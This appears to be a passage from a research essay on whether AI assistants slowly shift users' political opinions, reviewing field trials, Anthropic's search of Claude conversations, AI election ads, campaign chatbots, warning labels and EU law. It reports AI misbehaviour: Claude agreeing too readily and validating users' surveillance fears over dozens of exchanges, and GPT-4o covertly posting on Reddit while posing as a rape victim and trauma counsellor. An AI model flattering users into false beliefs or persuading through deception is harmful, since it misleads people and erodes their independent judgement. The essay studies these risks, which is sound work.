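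A trial of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.024 SD, or 0.6 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. Even a result of zero would therefore be informative, because it would make it unlikely that the original slant was moving the average user by even one point.

The two versions would have to differ in slant and little else. If the balanced one also gave longer or duller answers, people might use it less, and the trial could not separate the effect of slant from the effect of use. The trial would also not detect any influence that both versions shared. To measure that, researchers would have to take the assistant away from some people, as Zhao and colleagues did in their study of loneliness.

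Reducing an existing slant for some users is easier to defend than adding one, but the developer would still be experimenting on political opinions. The developer should ask for consent, and could describe the survey as covering many subjects so that people would not focus on one. It could also protect privacy by storing only each person's group and survey answers, separately from their chats. Separating the data would make it harder to tell weak influence from rare exposure, but a count of each person's relevant conversations would help, without anyone needing to read them.

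## What has been observed outside experiments

A developer's trial would measure how an assistant changes its users' opinions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a larger but less direct study that searched real conversations for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Sceptics look instead at elections and propaganda campaigns, and ask why there is so little evidence of AI's influence there when it persuades so well in studies.

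### A search through 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their own values.

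Language models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

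| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

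Moderate or severe potential was more common and depended heavily on the subject. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture or about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

These are rates per conversation, not per person. If severe distortion of beliefs occurred at random, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one-in-three chance of experiencing it within a year. The cases are probably concentrated among far fewer people, because potential was more common where users were in distress or strongly attached to the AI. Sharma and colleagues could not check this because they did not track users across conversations.

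In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude rarely invented things and mostly agreed too readily. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that someone was watching them, and over some 30 to 50 exchanges Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The suspicions grew to include relatives, colleagues and government agencies. Most conversations that could distort beliefs escalated in a similar way and resemble a gradual shift compressed into one sitting. But the users were already moving toward these beliefs, so this is evidence of flattery, not of a slant that a company or sponsor chose.

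### A rising trend and favourable ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People brought more personal subjects to Claude during that year, but the share also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Users may also have become more willing to confide in an AI. Or the models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that everything other than complaints about those mistakes made up more of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

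Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of all three kinds, and to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief. People who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it, so they have no reason to complain. Users rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, probably because regret was one of those signs.

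Training assistants on such ratings could reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a standard preference model, which is software developers use in training to predict which of several replies people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a distorting reply and had the model choose among up to 32 answers to each. The answers it chose were about as likely to be distorting as answers picked without it, so in this test it neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour.

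### Why potential is not a measured change in belief

Nobody asked these users what they believed before or after they talked to Claude, and there was no comparison group that didn't use it. A man who is certain that his neighbours are spying on him may be just as certain after the conversation, but Claude's replies would still count as having severe potential for distortion. Even signs of actual distortion don't show that Claude caused it. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" has reported a change, but he might have reached the same belief on a web forum.

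The rates could be too low or too high. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because people who come to regret a decision seldom return to tell the chatbot. But when a behaviour is this rare, even a small rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. If Opus wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

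The search also provides little evidence about slant. Its scale treats accurate information as a sign of no distortion and biased information as a sign of moderate distortion. A model that read one of the tenant's conversations about rent control would find accurate statements, a sensible tone and no sign of regret, so it would probably rate each of fifty such conversations "none".

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

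Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI systems out-persuade expert humans in studies but finds no sign of this in politics. His main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the same total, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, but reports 90% as the Republican share of the ads, not of the money. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists responded to the defeat by saying campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

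The total covers only ads that someone recognised as AI-made. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers find these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, so the count is too low. The ads it misses may be the better ones, since nobody noticed the AI's work in them.

Most of this spending also went to conventional ads that used AI-generated pictures or voices. Viewers cannot question an ad as they could a chatbot, so the failure of these ads is weak evidence about chatbots. It is somewhat better evidence about fabricated content, since some of the ads were deepfakes. James Talarico, whom Javaid describes as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the cycle, won his Senate race in Texas, though the fakes may have lost him some votes.

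### Foreign influence operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also describes hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that these accounts changed anyone's mind, though he has no measurement of their effect.

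OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, so its reports probably over-represent clumsy efforts. The first report is more than two years old. The Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped in October 2026 was more successful, because legitimate news outlets had already printed some of its fabricated stories. Like the ads, these operations mostly showed messages to strangers, whereas the large effects in studies came from conversation.

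### Chatbots that text voters

A few campaigns have used AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

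Other reports suggest that the low reply rate is typical. In April 2026 a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to support a liberal candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted more than 1.1 million voters and that over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. The candidate won easily, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the chatbot helped.

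Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a company that sells such chatbots, gives a more favorable figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, where he says that 5 to 10% of people respond. His company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. Both statements can be true if each person received several texts. Santalucia adds that 10 to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which may take less than an hour.

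With so few replies, even strong persuasion would have little effect overall. If 1.7% of targeted voters reply and each moves ten points on a 100-point scale, the average shift among everyone targeted is 0.17 points. The reply rate also reflects how voters react to political texts more than how well the AI performs. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over only once a voter answers. One recipient in Ohio, who sometimes gets five political texts a day, said they made her "super, super annoyed".

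### Attention and the cost of a persuaded voter

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) concludes that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention. Studies pay people to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign has to compete with everything else on their phones. Simon thinks changing a view someone already holds is harder still.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen and colleagues, estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 by traditional means, including the price of reaching people. A campaign with $10 million could then persuade between 133,000 and 208,000 people with AI, compared with 100,000 by traditional means. This advantage is real but much smaller than the near-zero price of generating text would suggest.

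A simple formula shows why. If *c* is the cost of one invitation, *r* the share of people who take it up and *p* the share of those whom the conversation persuades, then

cost per persuaded voter = *c* / (*r* × *p*).

If a text costs four cents, 2% of people reply and the chatbot persuades 4% of those, each persuaded voter costs $50. A chatbot twice as persuasive would lower that to $25, but if voters grew tired of such texts and only 1% replied, the cost would return to $50. Better models therefore make persuasion cheaper, but they have little effect on the reply rate, *r*, and heavy use of them may reduce it.

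### One case where AI persuaded people in the wild

The research organisation Forethought also sees a gap between how persuasive AI is in experiments and how persuasive it is outside them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) guesses that current AI systems fall somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional in overall persuasive ability, including skills such as building relationships and moving crowds. The experiments suggest the top of that range or above it, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve elsewhere. Linch is moderately uncertain about this view and calls it partly an overall impression.

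Linch also describes a contrary case, in which researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI's accounts seem to have changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users did. In OpenAI's laboratory test, in which paid raters judged similar written arguments, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry, partly because the AI had posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor.

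The two percentiles are hard to compare because one is based on raters' scores and the other on changed minds. But the case does show that AI persuasion can work on unpaid people who don't know they are in a study. It also fits Simon's argument, because everyone who posts on that forum has already offered their attention and asked for the opposing case.

### What polls and election results can reveal

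Tadepalli considers the election results his most compelling evidence. He argues that if AI messages had changed minds, the side that sent most of them should have beaten its polls, because the polls would have partly missed its late gains. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Others have found a miss of similar size. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, reports that Democrats were on course to win the national House vote by about 13 points, compared with 8.9 in the final polling average. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, compared polls with results for the national House vote and individual races, and found that Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points on average. Since 1998, the typical miss in either direction has been about 2.8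 points.

But a gap between polls and results can mean either that voters shifted late or that the polls were wrong, as political scientist Costas Panagopoulos points out in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026). Morris thinks the polls were wrong because pollsters misjudged who would vote. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14 points.

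If Morris is right, the miss is weak evidence about persuasion in either direction. Suppose AI ads added two points to the Republicans' margin in the last week, while errors about turnout hid 5.5 points of the Democrats' lead. Democrats would still have beaten their polls by 3.5 points. Even the typical miss of 2.8 points could hide a late switch by 1.4% of voters, since each switch changes the margin by two votes.

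Some kinds of influence would leave no gap between the polls and the result. If assistants had slowly moved people towards one party over two years, the October polls would already have included the change. A long series of polls might show the drift, but not whether assistants, prices or the president had caused it. People can also change their minds about issues that are not on the ballot, as the tenant may have done about rent control while still voting for the same party as before. Shifts in opposite directions, whether from flattery or from rival assistants, would largely cancel out in the national vote.

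The midterm results are evidence against a large late effect from AI ads, but not against a slow shift that the polls had already captured. Suppose Republicans had an 80% chance of beating their polls if AI ads had a large late effect, and a 50% chance if the ads had none. They did not beat their polls, which had a 20% chance of happening in the first case and a 50% chance in the second, so the odds of a large late effect should fall to two-fifths of what they were. With or without a slow shift already captured by the polls, the chance was 50%, so the result should not change the odds of such a shift.

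### Assistants that already have people's attention

People who consult an assistant of their own accord have already accepted the invitation in the cost formula, and many of them pay for the assistant. The 1.7% response rate among voters texted by a campaign is therefore weak evidence of how much influence a chatbot has when the same voters open it every morning.

WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) quotes a man who says voters now ask campaigns whether things ChatGPT told them about a candidate are true. Some campaigns use a service called Campsight to monitor what ChatGPT and Google's AI tell people. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study with advice for campaigns on how to influence chatbots' answers, for example by stating a candidate's positions more clearly online. The study found that chatbots often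 cited old YouTube interviews, which used to drop out of the news within a day.

These reports show that some voters ask assistants about politics and that campaigns want to shape the answers. They do not show that the answers changed anyone's vote, and the voters who checked the answers with a campaign clearly did not trust them completely. People can also pay attention to an assistant without paying attention to politics, which may be one reason hidden persuasion had so little effect in Kalla's field experiment.

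### What could count against the claim

Sceptics can fairly reply that these objections explain how gradual influence could exist without showing up in polls, but are not evidence that it does exist. If a big swing would have counted as proof of AI persuasion, and the lack of one counts as proof that the influence is subtle, then no election result could count against the claim, and so none can support it. The lack of visible effects is also consistent with assistants having no influence on political views at all.

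Trials could reveal slow influence by taking an assistant away from some users or giving some of them a more balanced version. Kalla's experiment was a comparable test, and it could have produced clear evidence of hidden persuasion but did not.

Proponents can best answer sceptics by saying in advance how large an effect they expect. A large trial could refute the prediction that a slanted assistant moves its average user by a full point in six months, but not a prediction of a hundredth of a point, because even a trial with tens of thousands of users could not distinguish that effect from zero.

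## What helps people contest the influence

To contest an influence, someone has to know about it, have evidence of it, identify a responsible party and have a remedy to ask for. The fourth premise, that nobody can contest an influence that no one has seen, covers only the first of these requirements.

The candidate in the fake bribe video has most of these. He knows he never took the money, the video itself is evidence, and he can ask platforms to label or remove it. But he may not find out who is responsible, because the maker can stay anonymous. The tenant knows which company runs her assistant, but she doesn't know that its answers leaned one way, and no single answer proves it. It is also unclear what she could ask for, since the assistant made no false claims to correct. The company could also dispute its responsibility if her own earlier questions partly caused the lean.

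People can sometimes resist an influence they could never prove, and experiments test whether warnings help them do so. Other people can also contest the influence on their behalf, and rules for AI companies depend on this.

### Telling people that the AI favours the other party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether doubts about a chatbot's politics make it less persuasive. The 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, had three exchanges to persuade each participant of the economists' view and was instructed not to invent evidence.

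Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may show some bias despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as the final word. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also read about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

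The details about Altman and the photographs were real. The researchers could make the same company look hostile to Democrats or to Republicans by choosing different true facts, and a slanted assistant might do the same.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the blank-screen group and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest message. The message cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). In the blank-screen group, 34.4% of people abandoned the belief altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the message. Without the material on Altman, the message cut persuasion by 23%. The general notice about bias had no measurable effect, though the experiment could have missed a reduction of about a sixth.

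The 28% may be an underestimate. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who already held the belief, and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that explains 0.2 of the 1.20-point change, the message removed about a third of the conversation's real effect.

In the transcripts, people who had seen the strongest version of the message wrote and argued more, and they showed little sign of dismissing the AI or losing interest. This suggests that the message helped people resist by arguing back, which they can do only when the AI is visibly making a case.

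### Telling people that the AI may be trying to persuade them

A message about party bias gives people a side to oppose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tried a more neutral warning in September 2026. They told people that language models can sound confident without being balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may "present information in a biased or selective way".

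In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing and zoning with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The models argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Some participants read the warning just before the conversation and others read nothing. A third group in the second experiment also learned which position the AI would defend.

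On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced the shift in people's views by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, though the range of error around the second estimate just reached zero. Telling people the AI's position in advance made no significant further difference. Orchinik and Rand estimate from both experiments combined that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

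That estimate depends on the method used to combine the results. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the pooled reduction from the warning was 2.1 points, which is a quarter rather than a half. The two calculations probably differ because some conversations moved people much further than others, and averaging percentages gives those conversations a different weight from averaging points. The evidence that the warning helped is strong, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

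### Why warnings failed with autocomplete

Warnings had no such benefit in the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

| Source of influence | Message | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arguing for economists' views (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | AI may be biased in some way | None measurable |
| Same chatbot | Its training data favours the other party | −23% |
| Same chatbot | The same, plus its maker's political ties | −28% |
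| Chatbots arguing against people's political views (Orchinik and Rand) | AI can be prompted to persuade and may be selective | −46% |
| Slanted autocomplete (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | The assistant is biased | None measurable |

One likely reason is that people can dispute a chatbot's arguments when it makes them openly. A writer who gets a suggestion mid-sentence usually treats it as help with her own thought rather than as an argument to answer. A warning also doesn't supply the points that the suggestions leave out.

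The wording of a warning also matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice described bias as a flaw that designers try to remove, and it had no effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it raised the possibility that someone had told the AI to persuade. People may be more guarded when they suspect an AI is trying to persuade them than when they think it is flawed. If so, the autocomplete warning may have failed partly because it described a flaw.

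Timing is a weaker explanation, because the autocomplete warnings failed whether people saw them before or after the task. Chance could also have hidden a small benefit. An experiment that gave the same warning to people facing an open argument, a slanted answer and a slanted suggestion would separate these explanations, but none of the three studies did this.

The tenant's assistant answers questions without visibly arguing, so the autocomplete result may fit her case better. The warning would also have to keep working for a year. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions straight after a short conversation, and people may soon stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

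The notices that chatbots already carry would be little help to the tenant even if she read them. Wachter and colleagues collected several, including one that ChatGPT displayed in 2024: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." If she had followed that advice, she would have checked her assistant's statements about housing supply and found them correct.

### When a warning costs people good advice

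DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for the consensus among economists and was instructed to stay truthful. By their standard, therefore, the message about party bias stopped some people from correcting a mistake. It also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots (by 0.10 SD) and their willingness to use AI to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 SD).

Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in generative AI. This reassuring result does not show that people became better at telling sound arguments from slanted ones. Someone can still trust AI in general while discounting every political argument it makes, including the sound ones. The experiments did not compare a misleading chatbot with an accurate and balanced one, and Orchinik and Rand say future work should test whether warnings preserve the benefits of accurate AI.

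Suppose an assistant's good evidence moves a person ten points towards the better-supported view, while its slant moves her two points away, so she ends up eight points closer. A warning that halves both effects would leave her only four points closer. It would reduce the influence of the slant but leave her worse informed than if she had not been warned. The same warning would help if the slant had a larger effect than the evidence.

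Political opponents can also use such messages to discredit an assistant that is giving honest answers. The risk resembles the liar's dividend, in which politicians dismiss genuine footage as fake. A false accusation of bias is harder to refute than a false accusation of forgery, because there is no original recording to check it against.

More specific advice might partly avoid this problem. A notice could suggest that the tenant ask for the strongest case on the other side, though neither study tested this. Asking would give her the missing arguments instead of only making her doubt the ones she has.

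### Accuracy rules and tests of balance

Developers can also change the assistant instead of relying on its users, most simply by requiring it to be accurate. That requirement weakened the case for conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, but it does much less when both sides can make many true points. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot also had instructions not to make anything up, yet more than a third of the unwarned participants abandoned their belief in three exchanges.

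The tenant's assistant would pass any accuracy test, so to catch its slant a developer has to test for political even-handedness. A natural method is to use matched requests, in which testers ask a model for the best case for a rent cap and, in a separate conversation, the best case against one. Graders then compare the two answers for detail, quality of evidence, hedging and refusals. If the case against the cap has six developed points and the case for it has two points and a disclaimer, the model has treated the sides unequally. Testers repeat this over many policies so that one odd pair does not decide the result.

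A model can pass this test and still give a slanted answer to the tenant, who asks what rent control does, not for one side's best case. Testers therefore also need to ask neutral questions and record which points the model raises, in what order and at what length. They then have to decide what a balanced answer would look like.

Rent control shows how hard that decision is. DiGiuseppe and Robison counted six beliefs as misconceptions, including the belief that laws limiting rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. By that standard, an assistant that stresses the harm to housing supply is telling the tenant what most academic economists think. Its accurate answer would still get a lower score on a test that required equal space for both sides.

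But economists' agreement about supply does not settle whether a city should cap rents. Someone can accept that a cap reduces building and still support it because she cares more about letting current tenants stay in their homes. A test based on expert consensus would pass an assistant that never mentioned this tradeoff. Testers could reasonably expect an assistant to follow the evidence on factual questions and present the competing values fairly, but a single answer often mixes facts and values, and graders will disagree about which parts are which.

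The choice of standard is also politically disputed. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe an American executive order against "woke" AI in the federal government and cite a December 2025 Reuters report that the United States would require companies to measure political bias in the AI they sell to it. Prominent Democrats have raised a different concern, that models reproduce the biases against social groups that appear in human writing. A model could become less biased by one of these standards and more biased by the other.

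Testing can still be useful when people disagree about the right standard. A developer can publish its questions, answers and grading rules, and critics can then dispute the standard publicly. This weakens the fourth premise, because critics can contest a slant this way without finding anyone whose beliefs it changed.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Publishing such tests is voluntary unless a law requires it. The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would cover "careless speech", which includes incomplete and one-sided answers as well as false statements, so it could apply to the tenant's assistant.

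Under the duty, a provider would have to make its models draw on varied and representative sources instead of favouring whatever appears most often in the training data. It would also have to report to public institutions and civil society on how it does this, and consult local people on especially contentious subjects. Wachter and colleagues want to regulate how models handle evidence and disagreement, rather than have a company or a government decide what is true. This avoids an official list of correct answers but leaves open how much weight each view deserves.

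They found no such general duty in existing EU law. The closest precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete. The chairman of a food supplement company sued in 2011 because typing his name produced the suggestions "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had a factual basis. He lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in 2013. The court reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection to the person they search for, even though the software only reflects what other people typed. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but once someone reported a violation, it had to act and prevent similar ones.

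The ruling helps show that a company can be responsible for text that nobody at the company wrote. It is much less useful to the tenant. The chairman could name two false and damaging suggestions about himself, whereas the answers from the tenant's assistant are true and damage nobody's reputation. She also has nothing to report until she notices the slant.

A claim for compensation would be even harder. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, under draft EU liability rules, a claimant would have to prove that the company was at fault, that the fault caused the AI's output, and that the output caused damage. They considered this incredibly difficult even with the company's technical documents, because careless speech does harm slowly and rarely causes a measurable injury or financial loss. To prove that the output caused damage, the tenant would have to show what she would have believed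 after a year with a different assistant.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act seems closer to the tenant's case. It bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques, and it does not require a victim to win a lawsuit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must be met. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The conditions would probably apply to her case as follows.

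| Condition | If a sponsor paid for the slant | If nobody planned it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Met | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable | Doubtful |
| They distort behaviour by seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Hard to show | Hard to show |
| The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Very hard to show | Very hard to show |

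In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the second condition broadly. It lists misdirection, where a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content, as a possible subliminal technique. It also cites a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. Lawful persuasion is exempt, but the Commission expects it to be open about the system's aims, which a secretly sponsored slant would not be.

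Manipulation does not have to be intended to count, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. Under the guidelines, however, a system should not count as using purposefully manipulative techniques if its manipulative behaviour is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. An unplanned slant in answers about housing would probably qualify for that exception.

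The third condition excludes minor influence. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by less than a point on a 100-point scale, if at all, and an authority would struggle to call that a serious impairment. The tenant's view shifted more, from mild support to mild opposition, but she must also have made a decision she would not otherwise have made.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mention wider harm to society mainly as something that may accompany these. A changed opinion about rent control is none of these. If she helped vote down a rent cap and her rent then rose, she would lose money, but thousands of other votes would have contributed to that loss.

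The guidelines require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case, although authorities may also consider cumulative effects and the number of people affected. Gradual influence that shifts the opinions of ten million people by a tenth of a point each could matter to a country and still fail this test.

Making a complaint is easier than meeting these conditions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, which can also start an investigation itself. The harm need not have happened yet if it is reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, as *Prohibited practices* by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur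 notes, so an authority could take a different view.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the ban took effect, found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The Act has a simpler rule for fabricated items, requiring deepfakes to be labelled whether or not they harm anyone. Chatbots have to make clear that they are AI, but the tenant can't learn from this which facts her assistant leaves out.

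### Systems meant to influence votes

A separate part of the AI Act covers systems "intended to be used" to sway an election, a referendum or the way people vote. It classes them as high-risk, so they are allowed but subject to requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Tools that only help a campaign with administration and logistics are exempt because voters never see their output.

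Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends on the word "intended". Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidance equates this word with "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A chatbot sold to win over voters would therefore be covered, but a general assistant would not, even if millions of people asked it about candidates and its answers leaned one way. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) criticises the Act on similar grounds, saying that it is very difficult to bring any AI application into the high-risk category.

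These high-risk duties also do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026. Until December 2027, a campaign's persuasive chatbot has to comply with the ban on manipulation and the transparency rules, but not with the high-risk duties.

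Even after 2027, this part of the law will help the tenant only if her assistant's provider says the assistant is meant to influence votes. A provider secretly paid by a sponsor would have good reason not to say so. Article 5 suits that case better, because the Commission distinguishes a system's manipulative objective from its stated purpose.

### Access for outsiders

The tenant cannot supply the evidence that most of these rules require, and outside critics can supply only part of it. Critics can find a slant in a public chatbot without the company's help, but to learn where the slant came from, they need the hidden instructions, the training guidelines or the sponsor's contract.

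Under the draft liability rules that Wachter and colleagues examined, claimants could not count on a court to order a company to hand over evidence about a general-purpose model. They could request evidence only about high-risk systems, which did not include general-purpose models by default. The AI Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". Wachter and colleagues thought regulators might come to treat disinformation as such a risk, but doubted they would include careless speech.

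A company can also invite outside evaluators, but how useful their access is depends on what the agreement lets them study. Evaluators allowed to test only for dangerous capabilities, such as help with hacking, could work there for months without learning anything about users' beliefs. To study gradual influence, they would need permission to run a randomised trial that measures users' opinions, and to publish the result even if the company disliked it.

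If such a study found a slant, the company could correct future answers quickly, but that would not undo the effect on the tenant. It could also tell people who had often asked about the subject which points its answers had played down. The conspiracy experiments tested a similar correction, but only for false claims and immediately after the conversation, so they do not show whether supplying omitted facts a year later would change anyone's mind.
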